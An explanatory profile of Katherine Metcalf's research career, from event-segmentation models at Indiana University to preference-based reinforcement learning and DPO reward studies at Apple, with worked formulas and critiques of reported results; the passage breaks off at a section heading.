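# Katherine Metcalf: Career and Research on Learning from Human Feedback at Apple

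## Who is Katherine Metcalf, and what career led to Apple?

Katherine Metcalf is a machine learning researcher at Apple who studies how AI systems can learn people's preferences from their behavior, such as choosing between two movements of a simulated robot, comparing two chatbot answers, or writing in their own style. Metcalf's publications begin in 2013 with work on the automatic analysis of regulations. Metcalf then worked at Indiana University on computational models of how people perceive events and relate to one another, and had joined Apple by April 2019. Most public information about this career comes from the author lists, addresses and acknowledgments in the papers.

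The computer science bibliography dblp lists Metcalf's first two papers at JURIX 2013, a conference on legal information systems, and at a workshop held alongside it. Metcalf wrote both with Alan Buabuchachart, Nina Charness and the AI researcher Leora Morgenstern. One paper describes sorting paragraphs of regulatory text by the type of regulation, how the paragraph is organised and how it refers to other text. The other describes extracting and expanding the lists in regulations.

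Metcalf then published five papers with David Leake between 2015 and 2019. Leake is a professor of computer science at Indiana University and a member of its cognitive science faculty. He has long been interested in case-based reasoning, where a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. The first two papers were about how a program might reason about who holds power over whom (2015) and how it might extract and predict how close two people are (2016). A 2018 paper used numerical representations of words to index medical records. The other two, from 2017 and 2019, are about events and are the most substantial work of Metcalf's Indiana years.

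### Where one event ends and the next begins

People who watch someone sit down, stand up and then jump see three events, even though the motion is continuous. Event Segmentation Theory, a psychological explanation of this, holds that people use a working model of what is going on to predict what comes next. When their predictions suddenly get worse, they conclude that a new event has begun and update the model.

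In 2007, Jeremy Reynolds, Jeffrey Zacks and Todd Braver implemented part of the theory as a neural network. The network received motion-capture recordings of people and predicted the next frame. Each frame consisted of 54 numbers, three coordinates for each of 18 points on the body. The network also kept a memory of the current event, which new observations could change only when a gate was open. The gate opened whenever the latest prediction error was more than 1.5 times the average.

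The researchers had set that 1.5 themselves rather than having the network learn it. In *Modeling Unsupervised Event Segmentation*, Metcalf and Leake (2017) set out to remove it by giving control of the gate to a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each frame, the agent could flip the gate or leave it alone. Its reward was the negative of the network's squared prediction error, so it earned the most by keeping the predictions accurate. The reward contained no information about where the true boundaries were.

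In the simplest version the agent observed a single number, the ratio of the current error to a running average. The average moved a twentieth of the way towards each new error:

new average = old average + 0.05 × (current error − old average)

Suppose the average error is 2 and a new frame produces an error of 4. The ratio is 2, and the average rises to 2.1. The old rule opens the gate because the ratio is above 1.5. The learning agent starts without this rule and must learn from experience whether opening the gate at a ratio of 2 improves later predictions. Other versions gave the agent more information, such as how far the body had moved since the last frame, how long ago the gate had last opened, or which event was coming next.

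The recordings showed 13 tasks in random order, each lasting three to four seconds. Metcalf and Leake found that the agent could learn to identify the true boundaries, and that information about prediction error was enough to do so. Although the title uses the word "unsupervised", the network had trained on 50,000 events with a perfect gating signal before the agent took over, and the agent's training episodes opened with 20 more perfectly gated events. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an agent can learn to run the gate without being told the boundaries if the network already predicts well, but it doesn't show that the whole system can learn from nothing.

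In a follow-up paper, *Unsupervised Hierarchical Temporal Abstraction by Simultaneously Learning Expectations and Representations*, Metcalf and Leake (2019) stacked copies of the model to handle events that contain smaller events, and called the result ENHAnCE. The bottom level starts as a plain predictive network. Once its predictions stop improving, it gains a gate and an event memory, and a clustering algorithm then groups the memory's states into prototypes, which serve as the level's "concepts". The level above receives input only when the gate below signals that a new concept has begun, and it learns to predict which concept will come next. The procedure adds levels until there is no regularity left for a new one to learn.

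Metcalf and Leake tested the model on language because people agree on what its units are. They took the first 30,000 words of George Orwell's *1984*, removed everything but the letters, and converted the text either to Morse code or to noisy numbers representing speech sounds. They scored each level's boundaries with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed boundaries that were real with the share of real boundaries the model found. On the speech sounds, the third level scored 0.92, compared with 0.81 for an earlier algorithm called hierarchical voting experts. That level also formed 4,862 concepts for a text with 4,748 different words, and the bottom level formed 42 concepts for 39 speech sounds. The similar totals don't prove that each concept was a word or a sound, but together with the boundary scores they are fairly convincing evidence.

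Results on Morse code were much worse. The third level scored 0.36, which was still better than the earlier algorithm's 0.10. Part of the difficulty is the code itself, since a human reader also needs to know where the letters end to interpret a string of dots and dashes. Metcalf and Leake deferred the question of how much each step of the procedure contributes.

### From Indiana to Apple

Metcalf published a first paper with Apple researchers while still working with Leake. In *Learning Sharing Behaviors with Arbitrary Numbers of Agents*, Metcalf, Theobald and Apostoloff (2018) asked how an agent can learn when to take its turn with a resource that only one party can use at a time, such as a stretch of road. They tested this with a tower-building game. In each round, every player passes, signals that it intends to place a block, or places one. The tower collapses if two players place blocks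 in the same round.

The learning agent faced scripted players who were passive, aggressive or erratic. Its model first predicted each player's next action from that player's own habits, then adjusted the prediction for what the others were likely to do. Finally, it summarized the predictions by player type. The phrase "arbitrary numbers" in the title refers to this last step. The summary stays the same size however many players join, so the agent does not need a new rule for every group size.

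The agent's success depended on how predictable the other players were. The initial model of individual habits predicted a lone passive player's next action every time and a lone erratic player's 78 percent of the time. When all three types played together, accuracy on the erratic player fell to 63 percent. The agent learned to take turns perfectly with one passive or one aggressive player, but learned no workable policy (its rule for choosing actions) against several erratic ones. It was also given every player's type in advance, information that Metcalf and colleagues admitted it would not have with human players.

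The affiliations listed on this paper help to date Metcalf's move to Apple. At the conference in July 2018, Metcalf was affiliated with Indiana University, while Barry-John Theobald and Nicholas Apostoloff were at Apple. By April 2019, *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants* (2019), by Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues, listed Apple addresses for all seven authors. The ENHAnCE paper appeared that August with funding from Indiana University's Precision Health Initiative. It acknowledges Theobald, Apostoloff and their Apple colleague Russ Webb for contributions to the model's design, so the two lines of work overlapped. Searches turned up no record of Metcalf's employer in 2013, an internship at Apple before the move, or a doctorate, including its title, year or adviser. Metcalf's five papers with Leake do not establish who the adviser was.

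### An assistant that talks the way its user does

The mirroring study is Metcalf's earliest paper on what a particular user wants from an AI system. People who get on well tend to copy each other's posture, expressions and way of speaking. Metcalf and colleagues wanted to know whether a digital assistant could earn trust by copying one of the user's traits, "chattiness". When asked for the time of the next meeting, a terse assistant answers "2 P.M.", while a chatty one answers "It looks like you have your next meeting after lunch at 2 P.M."

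Twenty people took part, seventeen men and three women. The sign-up form had a field for an "Apple email", which suggests the volunteers were Apple employees. The assistant was a "Wizard of Oz" system, meaning an experimenter behind a screen controlled it. Each participant made the same kinds of request (alarms, directions, weather, facts and so on) to a chatty assistant and to a terse one. Half used the chatty one first.

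Participants then tried the mirroring assistant. They imagined an evening out with friends and made requests prompted by pictures, so that written prompts wouldn't shape their phrasing. The experimenter scored the chattiness of each request from 1 to 5 and played the prepared answer with the same score. Answers about the weather ranged from "74 and clear" to two rambling sentences with advice about sweaters.

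Seventy percent of participants preferred the chatty assistant to the terse one, although only 60 percent were chatty by their own account. Participants generally preferred answers that matched their own style, but their self-descriptions did not always predict their preferences. Preferences differed significantly for web search, directions and weather, but not for timers or factual questions.

On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, the average trust rating rose from 4.0 before the study to 4.46 after the mirroring session, a statistically significant rise (p ≤ 0.01). The paper concluded that mirroring increases liking and trust, but the study's design doesn't really support a claim that strong. Everyone used the mirroring assistant last, after practice with the other two, and in a more playful scenario. The "before" survey asked about daily life with Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whereas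 the "after" rating followed a session in which a person chose the replies. No comparison group went through the same evening-out scenario with an assistant that did not mirror. Any of these differences could account for a rise of half a point among twenty people.

A second experiment tested whether software could do the experimenter's job. Metcalf and colleagues computed 95 acoustic features, including pitch and energy, from recordings of the requests. They trained ten standard classifiers on two tasks: recognising a chatty request, and predicting whether the speaker would prefer a chatty reply. For speakers absent from the training data, the best F-score was 0.84 on both tasks. When the training data included some recordings from the same speakers, the best scores rose to 0.86 and 0.87. Metcalf and colleagues took this as a sign that an assistant could detect the preference reliably. But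 an F-score can be high just because one answer is common. If 70 percent of the labels were "chatty", a rule that always answered "chatty" would score about 0.82. They reported neither the mix of labels nor a score for such a rule.

Apple still pursued the idea, and in February 2020 it applied for a patent with Metcalf as one of five inventors. The patent, *Generating responses to user interaction data based on user interaction-styles* (US 11769016), was granted in 2023.

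### The collaborators at Apple

Theobald has been Metcalf's most constant co-author, from the tower game to the most recent papers. Theobald earned a doctorate at the University of East Anglia and was a senior lecturer there. According to a profile by the university, Theobald is now a researcher and manager in Apple's machine learning research group and works on aligning language models with people's preferences using little data and computation.

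Metcalf and Theobald worked with Miguel Sarabia and Natalie Mackraz to develop "dynamics-aware" rewards, which let simulated robots learn from fewer human judgements. Metcalf, Theobald, Sarabia and Masha Fedzechkina studied whether programs can stand in for the people who make those judgements. Skyler Seto and Maartje ter Hoeve worked with Metcalf on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without first learning a separate scoring rule. Mackraz also co-wrote the 2025 paper on predicting a user's preferences from samples of their writing. Ter Hoeve, Metcalf and others organised the 2025 PALS workshop, *Active and Passive LLM Personalization*, on adapting language models to individual users.

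Apostoloff links the early work on assistants to a different set of papers, on what language models get wrong. *Whispering Experts* (2024), led by Xavier Suau, intervenes on a language model's neurons to reduce toxic text. A 2025 paper on fairness, led by Yinong Oliver Wang, accounts for a model's uncertainty when measuring whether the model treats groups of people fairly. Metcalf's most recent entry in the ML Anthology is *ExpertLens* (2026), led by Fedzechkina with Seto and Theobald among the authors, which finds that the internal features researchers use to steer a language model are highly interpretable. Metcalf is a middle author on all three papers, but more often appears first or last on the papers about learning from preferences.

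### Learning a reward from comparisons

The reward in the 2017 event model was a prediction error, which a computer can calculate. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a natural-looking walk, and most of Metcalf's work at Apple since 2022 deals with ways to work without one.

In Metcalf's work, a policy is the rule by which an agent or a language model chooses its next action or word. A reward function scores behaviour, and training adjusts the policy until its behaviour scores highly. When no one can write a good reward function by hand, researchers can instead ask people for preference labels, which are judgements that one of two behaviours or answers is better than the other. People find these judgements much easier to give than scores, because most can say which of two answers they prefer but few could say whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7.

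A reward model is a reward function learned from preference labels. To get from comparisons to scores, researchers need an assumption about how the two are connected, and the usual one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and the probability that a person prefers A is about 0.73. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A's reward is 3 higher than B's, it is about 0.95.

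Training uses the formula to infer the unknown rewards from the known labels. The computer starts with arbitrary rewards, calculates how probable they make each choice that people actually made, and adjusts the rewards to make those choices more probable. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 when a person picks A and 1.31 when a person picks B. When a person picks B, training raises B's reward and lowers A's.

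The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as rewards of 2 and 1, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself. The formula also allows for inconsistency, giving the person in the example about a one in four chance of picking B. This helps it tolerate careless labels, but it also makes one person who wavers indistinguishable from a group of people who firmly disagree.

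The last step is to train a policy to score highly on the reward model. Researchers call this preference-based reinforcement learning when the policy controls an agent such as a simulated robot and the labels compare pieces of its behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the same approach applied to language models. In both cases the policy learns from the reward model's scores rather than directly from people, so training rewards the policy for following any mistake in the reward model.

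The mirroring study shows how this can go wrong even when everyone labels honestly. If a single reward model were fit to all twenty participants, 70 percent of whom preferred the chatty assistant, it would score the chatty style about 0.85 higher than the terse one, because σ(0.85) is roughly 0.7. A policy trained to maximize that reward would be chatty all the time rather than 70 percent of the time, even with the six people who had not preferred it.

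## How can a robot learn a task from fewer human judgements?

A single comparison is easy to make, but a robot may need thousands. In one task from MetaWorld, a standard set of simulated robot-arm problems, the arm has to sweep a puck into a hole. PEBBLE, a method that Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021, does poorly on this task even with 10,000 preference labels, scoring 0.28 on a scale where 1 matches an agent trained on the true reward. At ten seconds per comparison, a person would need almost 28 hours to provide that many labels.

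Between 2022 and 2024, Metcalf worked on two ways to learn more from each human label. One trains the reward model to predict what the robot's actions lead to. The other estimates which moments of a clip led to its label. Metcalf also tested whether the programs used in place of people in this research are a fair substitute.

### The training loop

PbRL alternates between learning the reward and learning the behaviour. On walker-walk, where a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, the loop runs like this:

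1. The policy acts. It moves at random for 1,000 steps, then explores for 9,000 more without any task reward. The computer saves every step.
2. The computer picks pairs of clips, each 50 steps long. It trains three reward models side by side and chooses the pairs on which their predictions differ most.
3. A person, or a program standing in for one, says which clip in each pair is better.
4. The reward model trains on the labels. It gives each step a reward, adds up the rewards over each clip and enters the two totals in the Bradley–Terry formula.
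5. The policy trains on the new rewards until the next round, 20,000 steps after the last, when the computer picks new pairs.

Labelling stops after ten rounds, so a budget of 50 labels allows five pairs a round. Those 50 pairs contain at most 5,000 steps of behaviour, while the policy takes 500,000 steps during training. An ordinary reward model learns nothing from the other 99 percent. It also scores each step using only the robot's current state and action, without information about what the action leads to.

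### Rewards that encode what happens next

The unlabelled steps still show what each action did. Metcalf's method, Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics (REED), uses them to train part of the reward model to predict the result of an action, much as the earlier event models learned by predicting the next frame. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald introduced it in a 2022 workshop paper, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues presented the full version, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, at the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning.

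REED turns the robot's state and action into separate lists of numbers, then combines them into a joint representation. A single simple layer uses this to predict the representation of the next state. Because that layer is so simple, the joint representation has to contain most of the information about how actions change the state. The reward model is one more layer on top of the same representation. In each round, REED trains on the saved steps before it picks pairs for labelling.

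Suppose two leg positions have quite different raw numbers, but the same push from either one tips the walker over. Training on prediction should give them similar representations, so a label that lowers the reward for one fall should also lower it for the other.

Metcalf and colleagues tried two training objectives. Both use the cosine similarity between the predicted representation ŷ and the actual one y, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The "distillation" variant simply maximises it:

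loss = −cos(ŷ, y)

The "contrastive" variant requires the prediction to fit its own next state better than predictions from other steps do:

loss = −log [ e^(cos(ŷ, y)/τ) / Σₖ e^(cos(y, ŷₖ)/τ) ]

Here the ŷₖ are the predictions from other steps in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from near misses. The distillation loss can reach its minimum of −1 without the model learning anything, because giving every state the same representation makes every prediction perfect. The contrastive loss prevents this by penalizing the model when the right match fits no better than the wrong ones.

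The researchers added REED to PEBBLE and to PrefPPO, an older method based on 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues. They tested both on three movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and two MetaWorld arm tasks, running each task ten times with different random seeds. The labels in the main comparison came from a program that always chose the clip with more true reward.

Their score divides the true reward a policy earns by what a policy trained on the true reward earns, averaged over the whole of training. A slow learner therefore scores poorly even if it ends up walking well. These are the scores for PEBBLE with and without REED:

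| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | With distillation REED, 50 labels | With contrastive REED, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker-walk | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| quadruped-walk | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| cheetah-run | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

According to the paper's abstract, REED recovers "83% and 66%" of the performance of a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 38% and 21% without it. The 83% is for the contrastive variant on quadruped-walk, and the 66% is for the distillation variant on walker-walk. The paper's main table, however, lists the first result as 0.31 and shows 0.83 for a rival method, Meta-Reward-Net. The two cells are probably swapped, because the appendix and the 2022 version both list 0.83 for REED, with the same standard deviation that the main table lists for Meta-Reward-Net.

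The abstract also says that 50 labels achieve the same performance as 500 did with existing approaches, which is generous for two of the three tasks. On quadruped-walk, REED exceeds the claim, as its 50-label score nearly equals PEBBLE's with 1,000 labels (0.86). On the other two tasks, PEBBLE with 500 labels has the higher average, although the runs vary enough for the ranges to overlap. On cheetah-run, 50 labels with REED perform about as well as 200 without it. The reduction in labels is still large, ranging from fourfold to twentyfold depending on the task.

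The gain shrinks when labels are plentiful. Metcalf and colleagues repeated the tests with six kinds of synthetic labeller, some of which made mistakes, skipped pairs or declared ties. On walker-walk, the average score across all six is 0.21 for PEBBLE and about 0.54 for the distillation variant with 50 labels, and 0.83 and 0.86 with 1,000 labels. On quadruped-walk, however, there is a clear gap even with 2,000 labels (0.86 against 1.09). REED was less reliable with PrefPPO, where it helped on quadruped-walk but slightly lowered the cheetah-run score at 50 labels.

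Any extra training on the saved steps might improve the representation, so Metcalf and colleagues tested whether prediction itself helps. For comparison, they trained the model to match camera images with altered copies of themselves, a task that contains no information about what happens next. On walker-walk from images, prediction added a benefit beyond that of extra training alone, especially when labels were scarce. With 50 labels, image matching left PEBBLE's score at 0.06, while distillation REED raised it to 0.18. With 1,000 labels, image matching raised the score from 0.11 to 0.46, and REED raised it to 0.68.

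The results on the arm tasks are less convincing. The distillation variant used its loophole on both tasks when it worked from the robot's state, because successive states look so alike. The contrastive variant improved on PEBBLE with 2,500 labels, from 0.37 to 0.49 on pressing a button and from 0.15 to 0.21 on sweeping the puck. But REED also changes the shape of the reward network, and when the new network was tested without the predictive training, in the appendix, it scored 0.58 and 0.33, better than full REED on both tasks. The paper concludes that the new network makes no meaningful difference, which is true on walker-walk but not on the arm tasks.

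### Which moments earned the label?

A label covers a whole clip. If a person prefers the clip in which the arm opens a door, the label doesn't show whether the grasp, the pull or the idle moment afterwards led to that preference. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Many different sets of step-by-step rewards add up to totals that match the labels, and with few labels the reward model may learn a set that fails on new behaviour.

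*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) proposed a way to narrow the choice. Mudit Verma, of Arizona State University, did the work during an internship at Apple. An earlier paper, *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022), applied a similar idea to symbolic descriptions of what the agent observes.

The method trains a second model, a transformer, to predict the next state in a clip from all the earlier states and actions. Transformers weigh their inputs through a mechanism called attention, so the weights indicate how much the prediction relied on each input. Verma and Metcalf treat the heavily weighted steps as the best summary of the clip, and assume that a person judging it would have focused on the same steps.

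The method then shares out the clip's predicted total in proportion to those weights:

target reward for step t = (attention weight of step t) × (predicted total for the clip)

In a four-step clip, the arm might reach for a door handle, grasp it, pull and drift away. Suppose the reward model currently gives each step 2, for a total of 8. Attention weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 would split that total into targets of 0.8, 4, 2.4 and 0.8. The average squared gap between the current rewards and the targets is 1.76. Training multiplies this penalty by a constant and adds it to the usual penalty for predicting labels wrongly.

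The targets also add up to 8, so they redistribute reward within the clip without changing which clip the model predicts will win. If the total were −8, the grasp would have the most negative target, −4. The attention weights therefore don't indicate whether a step was good, and that information still has to come from the labels. When Verma and Metcalf made the new penalty so large that it overwhelmed the labels, the policy learned nothing.

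They tested the method on six MetaWorld tasks and three from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five runs each. It averaged 0.66 on MetaWorld and 0.59 on DeepMind Control, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for PEBBLE. It scored highest on all six MetaWorld tasks, with 0.55 against the next best method's 0.45 on opening a window, and 0.69 against 0.67 on pressing a button. On walker-walk it scored lower than SURF, a method that generates extra labels from the reward model's own confident predictions, and on quadruped-walk it was level with PEBBLE. On the window task, the method did better with 20 percent of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong.

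Giving every step an equal share of the total worked about as well as plain PEBBLE, so the attention weights contribute to the gain. Adding an objective that encoded dynamics, without credit assignment, gave a smaller improvement than the full method. That objective was not REED, so the result doesn't show which of Metcalf's two methods is better.

Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that what is important for the model's predictions may not matter to a given person. Their experiments can't settle this, because the judgements came from a synthetic labeller rather than people. The labeller added up the true reward over each clip, counting every step equally, so there was no pattern of attention for the method to match. The method still improved results, but the gains must come from something other than a resemblance to human attention, perhaps from steering the reward model away from arbitrary solutions.

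### Can a program stand in for the person?

The same objection applies to the REED results. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues addressed it in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They recruited 2,033 people in 46 countries through an internal annotation platform. The participants watched pairs of clips of the walker figure and chose the better example of standing, walking or running. They could also declare a tie or say they couldn't tell. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became its label.

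For each task, the researchers trained one set of policies on the crowd's labels and another on labels from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. Both sets used REED and 1,000 labels, collected over ten rounds. The scores are on the same scale as before:

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round (step 190,000) | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
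| | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Policies trained on human labels performed almost identically to those trained on synthetic labels until the last round of labelling, after which they fell behind, especially at standing. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that synthetic labels are a reasonable proxy for human ones until that point. They suggest that people find it harder to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target.

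Human labels had done better in the first round, which allows a direct comparison because everyone judged the same clips of mostly random movement. After 20,000 steps of training on those labels, the human-trained policies scored 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 on the three tasks, and the synthetic-trained ones scored 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96. The crowd often declared a tie, while the program never did. The researchers think the ties helped, presumably because forcing a choice between two equally bad clips teaches the reward model a distinction that doesn't exist.

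Policies trained on the crowd's labels and the program's labels could perform alike even when the labels often differed. In that first round, the crowd and the program gave the same answer on only 58 percent of the running pairs, yet running had the smallest difference in scores. Agreement among people didn't reliably predict performance either. Measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, shortly before the human-trained policies fell behind. For standing and walking, training only on the pairs that people agreed about most worked worse than training on a random selection.

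The rise in agreement doesn't fit well with the idea that the later clips were harder to judge. Another possibility is that people agreed with one another about something the simulator's formula doesn't reward. The score can't distinguish the two explanations, because it comes from the same formula that produced the synthetic labels. This gives the synthetic labels an advantage over labels from people with their own idea of good standing. But a difference in taste doesn't easily explain the crowd-trained "walk", which was a run, with both feet off the ground.

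The study leaves two gaps on learning from fewer judgements. It didn't test whether REED still beats PEBBLE when people provide the labels, because both sets of policies used REED. It also used 1,000 labels per task, the amount at which REED's advantage on walker-walk had nearly disappeared. Each label was a majority vote of fifty people, so the labels for one task required 50,000 individual judgements. A single owner teaching a robot with 50 comparisons would give far fewer and much noisier labels.

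### Work since 2024

Searches found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that directly compares REED or Hindsight PRIORs with newer methods. Later researchers have continued to work on the same problems, some with quite different approaches.

Credit assignment has attracted the most attention. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also weights individual steps within a clip. It describes itself as the first analysis of credit assignment in PbRL, overlooking Verma and Metcalf's paper from the year before. *PRIMT* (2025) compared learned rewards with true ones step by step and found that other reward models could get whole-clip preferences right while giving noisy rewards to individual steps, a failure Verma and Metcalf had already described. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step estimates learned from whole-clip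 labels are too unreliable to train on, so they update the policy from judgements of entire segments instead. If they are right, distributing rewards better across steps may be the wrong goal.

REED uses prediction only to shape the reward model's representation, whereas *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to plan. The agent predicts the results of possible actions and chooses those likely to bring either high reward or useful information. On MetaWorld, this method needed substantially less experience than methods that don't plan. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) needs fewer labels because it starts from a rough hand-written reward, such as the distance between an object and its target, and learns only the correction from people's comparisons.

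Most of this work still depends on synthetic labels, and newer evidence suggests that the programs that usually generate them leave out important features of human judgement. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's preferences changed with their beliefs about the agent's abilities, which a program that adds up rewards does not take into account. The kind of labelling error can also affect training. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained PEBBLE on a MetaWorld hammering task with 30 percent of the labels wrong. The average final return was 437 when the errors were random and 1,214 with one kind of error that depended on what the clips contained.

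## Do language models trained directly on preferences learn a reliable reward?

The robot experiments train a reward model first and then a policy. DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the first step. The trained model still has an implicit reward, which anyone can calculate from how much training changed its probabilities. Metcalf has co-written two papers on how this reward behaves. If the reward ranks answers badly, training has pushed the model towards the wrong answers, and developers who use the reward to label new answers will repeat the mistake.

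### How the reward model drops out

RLHF trains a language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. KL measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π_ref's, and β sets the price of moving them. The problem has an exact solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

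π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalising term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer to the prompt, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged the equation to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training made more likely and negative for answers that it made less likely. The second term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for any two answers to that prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, the term cancels:

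r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log(π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x))

DPO puts this difference into the formula and fits the language model, rather than a reward model, to people's choices. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as effective as existing methods, including RLHF.

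Suppose β is 0.5, and training makes answer A four times as likely as before and answer B a quarter as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.69 and −0.69, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.8. The prediction would also be 0.8 if A's probability had not changed and B had become 16 times less likely, or if A had become 10 times less likely and B 160 times less likely. DPO's loss is the same in all three cases, although in the last one the model is only a tenth as likely as before to give the answer people preferred.

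An answer can also have the higher implicit reward and still be the less likely one. If the starting model was 32 times as likely to write B as A, the same training leaves B twice as likely as A. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only when the starting model doesn't rank the answers this badly. They acknowledge that the best RLHF policy would favour B here too, so the problem is at least partly due to tying the model to its starting point. Such misrankings seem to be common after training. When Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, checked a DPO-trained model on its own training pairs, the preferred answer had the higher average likelihood per token (a word or piece of a word) only about half the time.

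### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

In theory, the implicit reward approaches an explicitly trained reward model as the data grows. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tests how close it gets in practice. Yong Lin did the work during an internship at Apple, and Metcalf is the fourth of nine authors.

They trained both kinds of reward with three language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on each of three preference datasets (HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback). They then measured how often each reward ranked the preferred answer higher, first on held-out pairs from the same dataset and then on the other two datasets plus Nectar, WebGPT and a collection of summaries. Guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-4, rather than people, labeled the pairs in UltraFeedback and Nectar.

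Two more experiments, on Gemma-2B, each changed one thing. In the first, the rewards were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the second, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but a different model, Llama-3-8B, wrote the answers.

The explicit and implicit rewards fitted the training data about equally well. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate in 52 percent of comparisons, essentially a tie. On unfamiliar datasets, it was more accurate in over 90 percent. Across the five settings where the test data came from a different distribution than the training data, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. With Gemma-2B trained on HH-RLHF, for example, both were 70.8 percent accurate on familiar data, but on the other datasets the explicit model averaged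 64.1 percent and the implicit reward 59.7 percent.

The explicit reward model usually did better than the implicit reward on unfamiliar data, but the gap was often much smaller than the accuracy both lost there. When Gemma-7B was trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit model's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 69.0 percent on the other datasets, and the implicit reward's fell from 79.9 to 67.7 percent. However, the implicit reward did about a point better than the explicit model when Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena and tested on UltraFeedback or Nectar.

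A few points of accuracy can matter more when the reward is used to label training data, as in iterative DPO. The model writes several answers to each new prompt (eight in this study), a reward scores them, and the best and worst become a preference pair for another round of DPO. Lin and colleagues ran this on Gemma-2B and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's, after adjusting for length. The win rate was 5.88 percent for the starting model and 10.09 percent after ordinary DPO. Two further rounds raised it to 13.86 percent with labels from the explicit reward model, but only to 11.13 percent with labels from the implicit reward.

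They concluded that iterative DPO should use an explicit reward model, and the result supports this well for this small model. They also saw potential benefits in choosing reinforcement learning over DPO. That is a larger inference, because both arms of the experiment trained with DPO and differed only in what labelled the answers. The study covers only English and models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

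### Why the two rewards differ

Lin and colleagues mentioned one possible explanation, that writing a good answer is harder than recognising one, and a DPO-trained model has to do both. Lin later helped test this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to judge whether a route through a network visited every point once and returned to the start. The implicit reward was right 99.3 percent of the time, although the same model couldn't produce a single correct route, so it didn't need to be able to write good answers to recognise them.

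Razin and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model scores an answer from the language model's internal representation of it, which tends to be similar for answers that mean similar things. The implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the exact tokens, so raising the reward of one answer can lower that of a paraphrase. The researchers trained both rewards to prefer a few ways of agreeing with a statement over a few ways of disagreeing, then tested them on reworded answers. The explicit model was still right every time, while the implicit reward was right about 2 percent of the time, far worse than guessing.

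In their larger experiments, after training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model was better at judging paraphrased or translated answers (66.5 against 60.2 percent), but the implicit reward was better at judging mathematics and code (72.0 against 62.1 percent). In 2024, Lin and colleagues had found the explicit model better on reasoning questions (83 against 72 percent), using Gemma-2B trained on the same dataset. The explicit model's advantage therefore looks fairly reliable when the wording changes, but much less certain when the subject changes.

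### When both answers become less likely

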